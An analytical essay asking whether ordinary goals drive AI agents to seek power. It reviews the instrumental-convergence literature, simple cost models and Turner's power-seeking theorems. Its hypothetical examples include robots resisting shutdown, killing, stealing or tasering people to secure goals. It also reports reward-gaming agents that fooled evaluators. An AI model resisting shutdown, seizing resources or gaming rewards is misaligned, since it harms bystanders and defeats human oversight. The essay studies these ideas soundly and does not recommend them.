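# Do ordinary goals require power-seeking, or only zero-sum competition?

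## What the dispute is about

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals (what they want for its own sake) have reason to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. The claim is central to the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence could lead to catastrophe. If almost any goal gives a capable agent reason to gain power, then giving it a harmless goal is not enough to make it safe. Power here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, through resources, access, options or influence over others. Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep power, and the dispute is over how much of it an ordinary goal requires.

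A robot sent to fetch a cup of coffee needs a charged battery, a way through the kitchen door and perhaps a little money, and it has to stay switched on until the cup reaches the desk. Both sides repeat the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and nobody seriously denies that the errand requires some power. On one view, the robot needs about that much, and a sensible robot stops there unless somebody gets in its way. On the other view, a spare battery would make delivery slightly more certain, a second robot would make it more certain still, and so would disabling the off switch. A capable enough robot would then have reason to keep gaining power long after it had what the errand needs.

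### The case that almost any goal leads to power

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that designers cannot count on a harmless goal to produce a harmless system. He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

His standing example is a robot that plays chess. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) gives the robot a utility function, a rule that assigns every outcome a number, and the number rises with each game the robot wins against a good player. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so it has reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it. If the roboticist keeps trying, it has reason to kill him, because its utility function has no penalty for murder. It also has reason to break into computers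 and rob banks, because more computing power and money would help it win more games. Where other people already hold the resources, Omohundro expects such a system to get them by whatever works, from trade to theft and killing. He also expects it to hurry, since whoever reaches a resource first can keep others from using it. Omohundro (2009) stated the general premise in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk about the paper: more space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, and the agent has no prior reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

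The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the claim its name and its usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. He wrote that several means would raise an agent's chances of realising its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He sorted these means into five categories: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals as they are), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. Neither he nor Omohundro emphasised the word "power". Later writers grouped the means under that word, as Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, because staying alive, knowing more and owning more all let an agent do more.

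Bostrom also argues that a superintelligence with no competitors would have reason to acquire more than a modest amount of resources, because an agent can always use a surplus, for instance for backups and defences. People gather far more than they need, largely for status, mates and influence, but he rejects the inference that a superintelligence without these social motives would settle for little. He allows that an agent may gain too little from expanding to justify the effort when resources are hard to acquire, or when other agents of similar power have already taken them. On his account, then, a strong rival can reduce the incentive to expand, which is nearly the opposite of the view that rivals create it.

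### Crawford's reply

Crawford (2023), in an essay on the blog The Roots of Progress, accepts most of the individual steps in the argument. He agrees that better hardware would help a chess robot and that a robot cannot fetch coffee if someone has switched it off. But he denies that every plan for fetching coffee must therefore include security measures, let alone world domination. On his view, an innocuous goal leads to dangerous power-seeking only under extreme optimisation pressure, meaning a demand that the agent keep improving its result, however small the improvement and however many resources it takes. He sees no reason why systems would face such pressure. Gaining extra power takes resources and soon brings very little in return, and people have an economic incentive to build systems that take return on investment into account.

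The essay separates limited tasks from what Crawford calls "unlimited, expansive" goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. He advises against giving any sufficiently advanced AI such a goal, so his view of the chess robot is close to Omohundro's. In a brief point about rivals, he cites an OpenAI hide-and-seek experiment in which the agents began to seize objects only after their opponents had learned to use them. He adds that a more intelligent agent might think many steps ahead, and that the experiment is therefore not strong evidence against power-seeking.

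Crawford argues only against the view that advanced AI is so dangerous that nobody could use it safely. He allows that reckless or malicious use could pose unacceptable risks. His economic argument concerns what people have reason to build, so it offers little reassurance to someone who doubts that builders can reliably produce an agent that works as intended and gives proper weight to the downsides of its actions.

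### Useful, pursued, pursued to catastrophe

Much of the disagreement so far comes from running several claims together. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, pulls apart three of them, and his names for them are worth keeping:

- Goal Realization: certain things, power among them, would raise the chance that an agent achieves its goal, for many goals and many situations.
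- Goal Pursuit: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Bostrom uses the word "implying" to get from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit, and Thorstad thinks the implication fails. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds a claim about degree. Thorstad pursues money in the sense that he hopes to receive a salary every month. Far fewer people rob banks than seek a salary, and hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity, which most people would find unappealing even if they thought they could get it.

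The same stages apply to the coffee robot. A master key to the building would make delivery more likely, so Goal Realization holds for that key. But the robot may not take the key, because fetching it takes time or because the robot gives weight to the owner's rules. In that case, Goal Pursuit fails for the key. Even a robot that takes the key has not set out to control the city.

Whether Thorstad's bank example applies to other agents depends on what they value. It works for him because he values many things at once. Omohundro's chess robot values only one thing, so nothing counts against robbery except the chance of failure and the time it takes. It is therefore much easier to infer that an agent will pursue something because it is useful when the agent has one value than when it has several, and much of the dispute is about which kind of agent builders will end up with.

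Tarsney has also worked out formally how power can be useful to an agent without helping us predict what the agent will do. He models an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events towards a final outcome, always taking the branch with the best prospects given its goals. He draws those goals at random to represent an observer who knows nothing about them. Power is convergent in a sense in this model, but often no measure of power can rank the agent's options until the observer knows something about what it wants. If a robot must choose between a key to the kitchen and a key to the garage, for example, the better choice depends on its errand, whereas a master key to both rooms would be better for either errand. Tarsney therefore finds convergence most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which few agents running errands have.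 *The Veto Variable* (2026) concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction", although it builds its own argument on instrumental convergence.

The right question is how much power an agent takes, and the interesting threshold is well below catastrophe. A robot that locks up the kitchen for a week to secure one cup of coffee has taken more than its task needs, though it threatens nobody's future. Evidence of such excess would support a strong form of convergence, but it would not prove Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

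### Goals with an end, and agents that stop

Whether there is a natural limit to the resources an agent would take depends partly on whether its goal is bounded or open-ended. An agent can fully achieve a bounded goal, such as delivering one cup of coffee, with a finite amount of resources. It can always achieve more of an open-ended goal, such as computing digits of pi or winning games of chess. Omohundro's chess robot has an open-ended goal, although "playing chess" may sound bounded.

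The other distinction concerns how the agent chooses. A maximiser picks the option with the highest expected score (the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities), even if the next best is only slightly worse. A satisficer accepts any option that meets a fixed standard. Suppose one plan delivers the coffee with probability 0.990, and a plan that keeps a second robot in reserve delivers it with probability 0.991. A maximiser that cares only about delivery chooses the plan with the second robot. A satisficer with a standard of 0.95 can accept the simple plan, but its standard also allows the elaborate one.

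A maximiser with a bounded goal may never stop, because it can always raise the probability that it has succeeded. Bostrom's example is an agent that builds 32 paperclips and then keeps checking them, provided that checking has no downside that matters to the agent. A satisficer with an open-ended goal, such as computing digits of pi, may not go very far, since a million digits might be enough to meet its standard.

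Omohundro argues that a self-improving system will come to maximise expected utility because other agents punish anything else. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste resources travelling in circles, and a clever adversary can make money from it. He thinks the system would look for such weaknesses and remove them, including ones that no competitor yet exploits, until it behaved like a maximiser. Tarsney assumes maximisation in his own model but says he is sceptical of such arguments. Bostrom observes that an agent loses little from some incoherence if it does not expect to meet a savvy bookmaker, or simply declines to bet. If so, the pressure towards maximising is weaker for an agent on its own.

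The value of gathering resources also depends on how much an agent cares about later rewards. Formal work on the subject usually gives the agent a reward function, which assigns each state of the world a number that the agent tries to make large over time. A discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards relative to immediate ones. With a factor of 0.5, a reward ten steps away is worth about a thousandth of the same reward now. With 0.99, it is worth about nine tenths, so the agent gains much more from gathering resources first and using them later. Thorstad reports that Alexander Turner and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that when the factor is close to 1, the best policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents around, but he finds little in their theorems to support this.

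### Alone, together, at odds

How other agents affect the amount of power-seeking depends on how the agents' interests relate, and there are at least four cases. An agent may be alone, like a robot fetching coffee in an empty building. It may be in a common-payoff game, where all agents receive the same reward, as when two robots both score once a cup reaches a desk. In a mixed-motive game, the agents have both shared and conflicting interests. For example, two robots serving different offices from one coffee machine both need it to work, but each would like to use it first. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain always equals the other's loss, as when two robots play chess for a point. Constant-sum games, where the scores always add up to the same total, work the same way.

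The difference shows most clearly in whether an agent gains by denying something to another agent. In a zero-sum game, an agent can gain by taking something it has no use for if its opponent needs it. In a common-payoff game, the same act lowers the taker's own reward. In a mixed-motive game, it can help or hurt the taker, depending on whether the other agent's loss protects the taker's share or ruins something both rely on.

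When there are several agents, the best amount for each to take also depends on how much the others take. Theorists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing its own strategy alone. For example, the two office robots might share one charger. If each expects the other to occupy it for as long as possible, each may do best by doing the same, even though both would get more work done if they took turns. Agents can also face a security dilemma, even when their final goals don't conflict. In a security dilemma, steps one agent takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. If one robot fits a lock to the charger as a precaution, the other has a reason to get the key.

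Ordinary goals and zero-sum competition can therefore overlap. Winning at chess is an ordinary goal, and the game itself is zero-sum. But the alarming parts of Omohundro's story happen outside the game, between the robot and a roboticist or a bank. The robot even has a reason to keep its opponents alive, since it scores only by beating good players. A bounded goal can also put an agent in any of the four settings, and a single opponent who can unplug the agent can turn a task it would otherwise do alone into a conflict.

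### What each explanation predicts

When an agent takes more power than it had, the cause may be something other than need or convergence. In a 2022 experiment that Thorstad recounts, Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys in a simple game. When placed where keys were plentiful, the agent collected keys and ignored the chests. This behaviour is better explained as a habit left over from training than as hoarding, because keys are useless to an agent that opens no chests.

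In 2022, Anthropic researchers asked language models whether they would pursue wealth or object to a change of goal, and took the answers as a sign of emerging instrumental goals. Crawford replies that a system trained mostly on human text may well imitate it by expressing a liking for money or survival, but that this is no evidence that the system would scheme to get them while working on something else.

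The wording of a goal can also matter. Russell imagines a system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours to speed up its trials. The instruction specifies speed but none of the limits its author took for granted. When Thorstad suggested the plan to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, it refused and gave the obvious moral reasons. A model's answer about an imagined case is weak evidence of what an agent with real tools will do, but the exchange illustrates how much a system's behaviour depends on how it interprets its instructions.

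If agents take more when someone opposes them, that doesn't distinguish need from convergence, because opposition increases what they need. A robot facing a locked door, for example, needs a key. If an unopposed agent with a bounded task takes more than it needs, that is much stronger evidence of convergence, provided that it still does so when the instruction is reworded. The explanations can also hold for different agents, or both apply to the same one.

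| Explanation | Bounded task, no opponent | Opponent present | What else changes the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need sets the limit | Taking stops at what the task requires | Taking rises with the opposition | The difficulty of the task |
| Convergence is strong | Taking exceeds what the task requires | Taking exceeds even the raised need, unless rivals make it too costly | Greater capability and a longer planning horizon increase it |
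| The cause lies elsewhere | Excess comes and goes with wording and training | Opposition matters mainly as a cue for a trained or imitated response | Ambiguous instructions, habits from training, imitation of human text |

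## Fetching coffee and making 32 paperclips: bounded tasks with no opponent

The usual examples of a small task that leads to enormous demands are Russell's coffee robot, Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips, and a machine that holds down a button. In each, the demands grow because the agent can always make success slightly more likely and loses nothing by doing so, and the size of the goal has little effect on them.

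In Russell's lecture slides, the robot concludes from his line about being dead that it must disable its off switch and "Taser all other Starbucks customers". He gave a stricter version in an online exchange, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. There he puts the robot in a toy Markov decision process, a formal model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions whose results may depend on chance. The robot is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A human has some probability, however small, of switching it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell says that the best policy necessarily includes pressing the button, and that this is simple mathematics.

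The mathematical argument depends on the button having no downside for the robot. Suppose that the human would switch the robot off on one trip in a thousand, and that pressing the button delays the coffee by one step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the delay reduces the robot's reward by 1%, while preventing shutdown preserves only 0.1%, so the best policy is to leave the human alone. The example also isn't quite free of other agents, since a human can switch the robot off, and fear of being switched off by others raises separate problems.

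Bostrom's paperclip maker has no opponent, yet it keeps checking its 32 paperclips. Each batch of tests helps much less than the one before, but the agent still gathers more resources to run the next. The example comes from a footnote that opens with the condition "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so". Crawford omits this condition when he quotes the passage to argue against it, although his own objection is largely that such plans cost too much.

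Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in a wiki about making AI systems safe, describes an agent that maximises the probability of a button staying pressed for as long as possible. The agent would build fortresses to protect the button, and energy stores to maintain the fortresses and repair the button. According to the entry, for every plan that succeeds with probability 0.999..., another plan does slightly better by using up one more star. Under the entry's general condition, a maximiser will use every joule of energy there is if every plan has a better alternative that uses one more joule.

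But "as long as possible" makes this an open-ended goal, so the fortresses are weak evidence about bounded ones. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives a better example. An agent gets a utility of 1 if at least one car is painted pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. The agent still prefers a 0.9999 chance of at least one pink car to a 0.999 chance. It would turn all reachable matter into pink cars if that made it even very slightly more certain that at least one car was pink.

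### The price of being sure

A small calculation shows how much depends on cost. It is only an illustration, with numbers chosen for convenience. Suppose that r units of resources give an agent a success probability of 1 − e^(−kr), where k measures how much each unit helps. The first unit helps most and each later one helps less. Success is worth V to the agent and every unit costs it c, so its expected payoff is

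V(1 − e^(−kr)) − cr.

At any point, a little more of the resource adds value at the rate kVe^(−kr). The agent should stop when that rate has fallen to c, which happens at

r* = (1/k) ln(kV/c).

This holds if kV is greater than c. Otherwise even the first unit costs more than it brings, and the agent should not start. With k set to 1, the results look like this:

| Prize V | Unit cost c | Best amount r* | Chance of success | Amount that gives 99% |
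|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4.6 | 99% | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 9.2 | 99.99% | 4.6 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 9.2 | 99.99% | 4.6 |
| 100 | 0.000001 | 18.4 | 99.999999% | 4.6 |
| 100 | 0 | no limit | as close to 100% as supplies allow | 4.6 |

Making the prize a hundred times larger only doubles the amount of resources the agent wants. Dividing the cost of resources by a hundred has exactly the same effect, because only the ratio of prize to cost matters. (Against a rival who is also spending, demand can instead rise in proportion to the prize.) When the cost is zero, there is no best amount, because a little more would always be better. An agent fetching one cup of coffee then takes everything within reach.

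On this curve, demand stays small even when the unit cost is very low. For an agent to want even 100 units for a prize of 100, the unit cost would have to fall to about 4 × 10^(−42). But that depends on how quickly the benefit of extra resources runs out. If the success probability were r/(1 + r) instead, the best amount would be √(V/c) − 1. At a unit cost of 1, the agent would then want 9 units for a prize of 100 and 99 units for a prize of 10,000, and each hundredfold fall in cost would multiply its demand by roughly ten. Someone who expects extra safeguards to keep helping slowly for a long time should therefore worry more about low resource costs than someone who expects a second lock on the door to add almost nothing.

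Bostrom's wider argument for unlimited acquisition depends on the effort of acquiring resources falling towards zero. He argues that once an agent can build a self-replicating spacecraft, one launch is enough to acquire a large part of the universe, which could be worth doing even for an agent that cares only about one small region. A robot in an office kitchen has no such technology, so it falls under his exception for agents that find resources hard to acquire.

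An agent has reason to limit the resources it uses on a task mostly because it could use them for other things. Arbital gives the example of a trip to San Francisco. A $20,000 ticket would get you there, but a $400 ticket is probably the smarter choice given your other goals. An agent that wants only coffee has no other goals, so it loses nothing by spending all its money on the coffee.

Even that agent has one reason to stop, because gathering resources can spoil the task. Someone building a fortress around a button, for example, may drop a beam on it. Suppose that resources are free in the first version of the calculation, but that each unit carries a 0.1% risk of ruining the errand. The chance of success is then highest at ln(1,001), or about 6.9 units, and gathering more makes the coffee less likely to arrive. Arbital's condition about the extra joule fails at that point, since no plan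 with more joules is better. A more capable agent could gather resources with less risk, so it would gather more before stopping. This limit also reflects only the risk to the errand, not harm to anything else.

### Who pays for the fortress

Crawford argues that building fortresses or burning a star for the sake of the button would have "spectacularly bad ROI". A real paperclip factory, he adds, would be run for profit and would avoid flooding the market. In terms of the calculation, he expects c to be part of what the agent optimises. This reply works for the button and the paperclips, since even a modest cost ends both plans early.

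An agent can maximise expected utility and still search only mildly among its possible strategies. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* considers an agent that must do a task while making efficient use of limited computing power. Looking for a better plan uses some of that power, so the agent has to weigh the benefit of searching further against the power it would use. Bostrom's endless tester, by contrast, loses nothing by running another test.

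The factory example is less reassuring than Crawford makes it sound, because profit is an open-ended goal. A factory that maximises profit stops making paperclips once the market is full, but then has reason to move into staples. Attention to return on investment prevents waste, such as the thousandth test of a paperclip, but it sets no limit on an agent acquiring resources that earn back more than they cost.

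A harder problem for Crawford is that the agent may not bear all the costs of its actions. Suppose that a unit of resources costs 1, but the robot bears only 0.01 of that and the rest of the office bears 0.99. With a prize of 100, the robot takes 9.2 units, where 4.6 would have been best for everyone together. The extra 4.6 units raise the chance of coffee from 99% to 99.99%, which is worth about 1, but they cost 4.6, and the office bears nearly all of that. The robot is still maximizing its own return. A builder who counts the electricity bill but not the other customers' time has an incentive to build such a robot, and the pain of the customers tasered in Russell's queue appears in nobody's accounts. Laws and liability could put some of those costs back on the builder, but then the restraint would come from those rules rather than from the economics of fetching coffee.

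Russell would change the objective. He proposes a robot that aims to satisfy human preferences, is uncertain what they are, and treats human behaviour as evidence about them. If a person reaches for the off switch, that suggests the robot is doing something wrong, so it has reason to let the person switch it off. Such a robot doesn't need an advance list of everything people would mind, but it needs a good way to learn what they mind and to take account of people other than its owner.

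Either approach works only if builders get the system they wanted. Crawford's essay lists cases from a 2020 DeepMind paper in which they did not. One agent was supposed to put a red block on top of a blue one, but it was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over. Another was supposed to learn to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera so that the human evaluator thought it had succeeded. An agent trained to keep its costs down might likewise learn to reduce only the costs that somebody records. Crawford fairly points out that when he wrote in 2023, there was plenty of evidence of agents gaming their rewards, but he had found no strong evidence of agents seeking power for the sake of a benign goal.

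### Content with 99 per cent

A satisficer doesn't seem to need more resources when the prize grows or when resources become easier to get. In the table, 4.6 units give a 99% chance of success in every row, so a satisficer with a standard of 99% can always stop there.

A satisficer can stop at 4.6 units, but a plan using 900 units also meets the 99% standard. To conclude that it will stop at 4.6, we need another assumption, such as that it acquires resources in small steps and stops as soon as it reaches 99%, or that it takes the acceptable plan that uses the fewest resources. Arbital makes the same objection, and adds that at many steps in an agent's thinking, "take the highest-ranking plan" would be just as easy to program as "take any high-ranking plan". If a designer chooses the first option at such a step, that part of the satisficer maximises.

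Stuart Armstrong (2011) argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that becoming a maximiser is a simple way for a satisficer that can rewrite itself to meet its target. An agent that always makes the best decision does at least as well, on average, as one that sometimes settles for less. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers unless their designers rule this out.

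Readers objected at once that a satisficer which already meets its target has no need to change. Armstrong agreed, but replied that a satisficer which meets its target by staying as it is will never do anything. One reader then gave a case in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips and goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine and average 8.5, which misses her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten and average nine. Sally knows this, so she turns herself into a maximiser before the coin toss.

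Sally could avoid this in two ways, but neither is quite satisfactory. She could decide before the toss to refuse the nine paperclips, without rewriting anything. Armstrong took this to mean that a satisficer which plans ahead will often behave like a maximiser. Another reader pointed out, however, that when several whole strategies meet the target, such an agent can still choose among them by its old rule. Alternatively, Sally could regard every paperclip after the ninth as worthless. Then she averages 8.5 either way and gains nothing by changing. But she is now a maximiser with a cap on her utility, and she still has Bostrom's reason to keep checking the first nine paperclips. Armstrong had noted that an agent of this kind may obsessively count the paperclips it has.

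Armstrong's title overstates his argument. Becoming a maximiser is one acceptable plan among many, and he calls it the easier one when the task is complicated and the agent can easily rewrite itself. For a robot fetching coffee from down a corridor, walking is surely simpler than redesigning its own mind.

A satisficer that can't alter itself might still build a maximiser to do its task, and the maximiser might cause harm by overdoing it. Crawford calls this "piling speculation on top of speculation", and he is probably right about a kitchen robot. The worry is more serious for an agent that normally writes and launches programs, since building an optimiser may be the easiest way for it to do the task. Even then, the danger depends largely on what the new program can affect. A route planner finds the shortest way to the kitchen and is harmless because it chooses only among routes.

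The quantilizer, which Arbital credits to Jessica Taylor, is one design meant to avoid both problems. Roughly, it aims for the top 1% of the outcomes it can expect, without trying to pick the best one. Suppose it has 10,000 ordinary ways of getting coffee and picks at random from the best 100. If one of the 10,000 involves a fortress, the quantilizer chooses it with a probability of at most 1 in 100, whereas a maximiser would certainly choose it if it ranked first. Arbital also considers a quantilizer less likely than a satisficer to rewrite itself as a maximiser. But a quantilizer tends to fall short where good results are very unlikely to begin with.

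Arbital's best guess for how to make an agent paint one car and then stop is to combine mild optimisation, a small and clearly achievable goal, and a penalty for side effects. The wiki and Crawford therefore agree that a machine which does its errand and stops is possible, but they disagree about where it would come from. Arbital argues that most possible utility functions lack these properties, so engineers must add them deliberately, and if they fail the agent falls back to the default. But nobody who builds a coffee robot picks its utility function at random, and the incentives Crawford describes do influence what builders try to make, though they have much less effect on whether the attempt succeeds.

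### Bounded but hard

So far, this section has treated bounded tasks as needing few resources. That is true of fetching coffee but not of many other bounded tasks. In the calculation, a difficult task has a low k, meaning that each unit of resources helps only slightly. If k is 0.001 and the unit cost stays at 1, the agent should not start the task for a prize of 100. For a prize of 10,000, it should acquire about 2,300 units, which give it a 90% chance of success, compared with 9.2 units for the easy version. A satisficer that requires a 99% chance would want about 4,600. The task needs these resources, but an agent that gathered them would still be seeking a great deal of power.

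In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2023), Rob Bensinger builds his argument on hard tasks, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation (software that reproduces the working of a human brain). This goal is bounded because the task is finished once somebody has invented the software. Bensinger claims that if we picked a plan at random from all the writable plans that would succeed, weighted by length, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. Success at something so difficult usually requires knowledge and technology that can do many other dangerous things. Plans that collect resources and remove threats are also more likely to succeed, and people are both a resource and a potential threat. He places the danger "in the task itself" rather than in any special feature of the agent.

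Alexander Turner, whose doctoral research was on instrumental convergence, replies that this is a different claim, which he calls success-conditioned convergence. Instrumental convergence is about most *goals*, whereas Bensinger's claim is about most *plans* that achieve one hard goal. Turner argues that Bensinger's claim can't be a fact about tasks alone, because "most plans" has no meaning until someone specifies how likely each plan is. Drawing successful plans at random, weighted by length, already assumes something about how an AI chooses. An AI with an aversion to lying would settle on different plans from one that hates people.

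On Turner's account, the world does determine the alignment tax, which is how much the chance of success drops when an agent restricts itself to safe plans. The danger comes from the task itself if it has no safe solution, but if safe solutions are easy to find, any danger comes from how the agent chooses plans. In between, the world determines the size of the tax, and the agent's way of deciding determines whether it accepts the lower chance of success. Turner allows that training a system hard for success might well produce one that selects dangerous plans, partly because there are so many of them, so he isn't arguing that advanced AI would be safe.

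One of Turner's readers thought that this left Bensinger's argument mostly intact. If you close a door between two equal containers of gas, you will almost never trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because very few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. A fast enough door could in principle let particles through in one direction only, but this hardly weakens the explanation. The reader suggested that counting plans might likewise be a good first guess about AI, but did not claim to know that it is. The comparison is imperfect because AI systems, unlike gases, are trained. Developers put a lot of work into changing which plans a system prefers, with results that are open to dispute.

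The tax is also a better guide than boundedness to which tasks are ordinary. If waiting in the queue delivers the coffee with probability 0.990 and tasering the customers delivers it with probability 0.991, then for a prize worth 100, tasering adds 0.1 in expected value. An agent that counts the customers' pain as a loss greater than 0.1 will wait. For whole-brain emulation, nobody knows the corresponding probabilities, and the difference between them could be worth most of the prize.

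## One agent in a maze: what the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner's own research counts goals rather than plans. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied a single agent in a small world that it can see completely. They proved that for most goals the agent might have, in a precise sense of "most", the best behaviour keeps options open. Several later theorems build on this one, and philosophers have criticised it in detail.

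The theorems model the world as a Markov decision process, as Russell did for his coffee robot, and assume a finite number of states. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest possible discounted total reward. The model has only one agent. A ghost in the maze, or an engineer who can press the off switch, can appear only as part of the fixed rules that govern moves from one state to the next.

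POWER, in capitals, measures how well placed the agent is in a state s:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount factor, V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can achieve from s under a given reward function, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. The average runs over many reward functions. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front turns a total over the whole future into something like an average per step. Otherwise, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

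Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In a dead end, the agent collects the same reward forever, so POWER is 1/2. If the agent can choose between two places and stay in the better one, POWER is 2/3. If it can visit one of the two places but has to leave after every visit, POWER lies in between, at about 0.58 for a discount factor of 0.99.

### Two doors, three outcomes

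In a simple case, the agent faces two doors. One leads to outcome A, and the other leads to a choice between B and C. All three outcomes are final, and the agent cares only about which one it gets. If their rewards are independent and random, each outcome has a one-in-three chance of being the best. The door to B and C is therefore the better choice two times in three.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, make the same argument by counting, using Pac-Man as their example. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can eat a cherry or an apple. Under a goal that gives death 10 points, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, going left is best. Swapping death's points with those of either fruit makes going right best. Each of the two goals that make going left best has two such swaps, each producing a different goal, so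 going right is best under four of the six ways to assign the points.

The general proof works by relabelling states. It applies when the futures open to the agent after one action include a copy, under different labels, of all the futures open to it after another. Swapping the labels then turns any reward function that favours the smaller set of futures into one that favours the larger. Turner and colleagues use this to prove that, among all the ways of rearranging a reward function's rewards among the states, at least as many favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Turner and Tadepalli prove a stronger result. If n distinct swaps each have this effect, at least n times as many rearrangements favour the larger set.

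The theorem compares only goals for which one door is strictly better than the other. If a robot wants coffee and there is a coffee machine behind each door, both doors are equally good, so that goal is not part of the comparison. Nearly every errand could be like this without contradicting the theorem.

The agent also knows its own goal, so the two-in-three chance applies only for an outsider who doesn't. An agent that wants B takes the door to B and C because it leads to B, and would lose nothing if someone blocked the way to C.

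### What another option is worth

An agent may usually prefer more options but gain very little from them. If the rewards of n options are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance that all n fall below a value x is xⁿ, so the best option is worth n/(n + 1) on average.

| Options | Average value of the best | Gain from one more option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
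| 9 | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

A single agent has an incentive to gain options even without an opponent, but the incentive shrinks quickly as its options increase, and a short delay can then outweigh it. When an agent must choose between a set of 9 outcomes and a separate set of 99, the larger set contains the best outcome for 92% of randomly drawn goals. If the larger set is one step further away, with no reward on the way and a discount factor of 0.9, only 36% of goals still favour it. In the example with the two doors, where the agent chooses between one outcome and two, the same delay only reduces the share that favours B and C from 67% to 60%.

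These figures depend on the even spread of rewards. Suppose instead that there are 100 possible outcomes, and the agent values one of them at 1 and the rest at 0. If an observer doesn't know which outcome the agent wants, the expected value of having 9 options is 0.09 and that of having 99 is 0.99, so returns don't diminish. If the agent instead values every outcome at 1 except one, which it values at 0, a single option is already worth 0.99 on average, and a second raises that to 1.

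A coffee robot resembles the agent that values one outcome in a hundred, except that it knows which outcome it wants. If it can already reach that outcome for certain, access to the other 99 is worth nothing to it. If it can't, it needs whatever gives it access to that one. The average obscures this difference because it combines agents that already have the access they need with agents that don't.

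### Staying switched on

Turner and colleagues prove one result about keeping options open that holds for every discount factor, but they note that environments rarely have the exact symmetries it requires. Their results about shutdown apply much more widely, but they concern an agent with a discount factor of 1, which cares only about its long-run average reward. For any given state where such an agent could stay for ever, most reward functions lead it to end up somewhere else. Shutdown is usually a state that the agent can never leave, so the best policy tends to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, death leads only to a "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other endings possible. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

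This result fits errands poorly, because a perfectly patient agent ignores anything temporary, such as getting a cup of coffee to a desk by ten o'clock. At the other extreme, an agent with a discount factor of 0 looks only at the next state. If two doors each open onto a corridor, and the rewards for the two corridors are independent and random, that agent is equally likely to choose either door, whatever lies beyond the corridors. Turner and colleagues show that a position with more POWER at a discount factor of 1 still has more at factors close enough to 1. They leave for future work the connection between what is optimal at 1 and what is optimal just below it.

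Gaining more POWER can also require a detour. In one of the paper's examples, an agent at a junction can go north, where it can reach three final states, or north-east, where it can reach only two of those three. For a perfectly patient agent with evenly spread rewards, POWER is 3/4 in the north and 2/3 in the north-east. Yet going north-east is best for two reward functions in three, because for those the north is a detour. Similarly, a robot on its way to an unlocked kitchen has reason to walk past the cabinet with the master key, because fetching the key would take it out of its way.

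Keeping options open can even make an agent more careful. Turner and colleagues suggest that in a room with a vase, optimal policies tend not to break the vase straight away, because doing so rules out every future in which the vase is intact.

### Agents that fall short of the best policy

The 2019 results are about optimal policies, which no large AI system follows. Assuming that an agent acts optimally can also greatly overstate its power. For example, one possible policy is to buy the ticket that turns out to win the lottery, but nobody would say that you have the power to win the lottery.

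In an appendix, Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER that depends on what the agent knows how to do. Suppose the agent can easily reach two outcomes by going left. Going right makes three outcomes possible, but two of them each require one particular action out of an astronomical number. If each outcome's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the original measure gives 2/3 for the left and 3/4 for the right. An agent that can't find the two special actions has only one usable outcome on the right, worth 1/2, so going left gives it more power. Once it learns those actions, going right gives it more power. An agent can thus gain power by learning, without taking anything from its surroundings.

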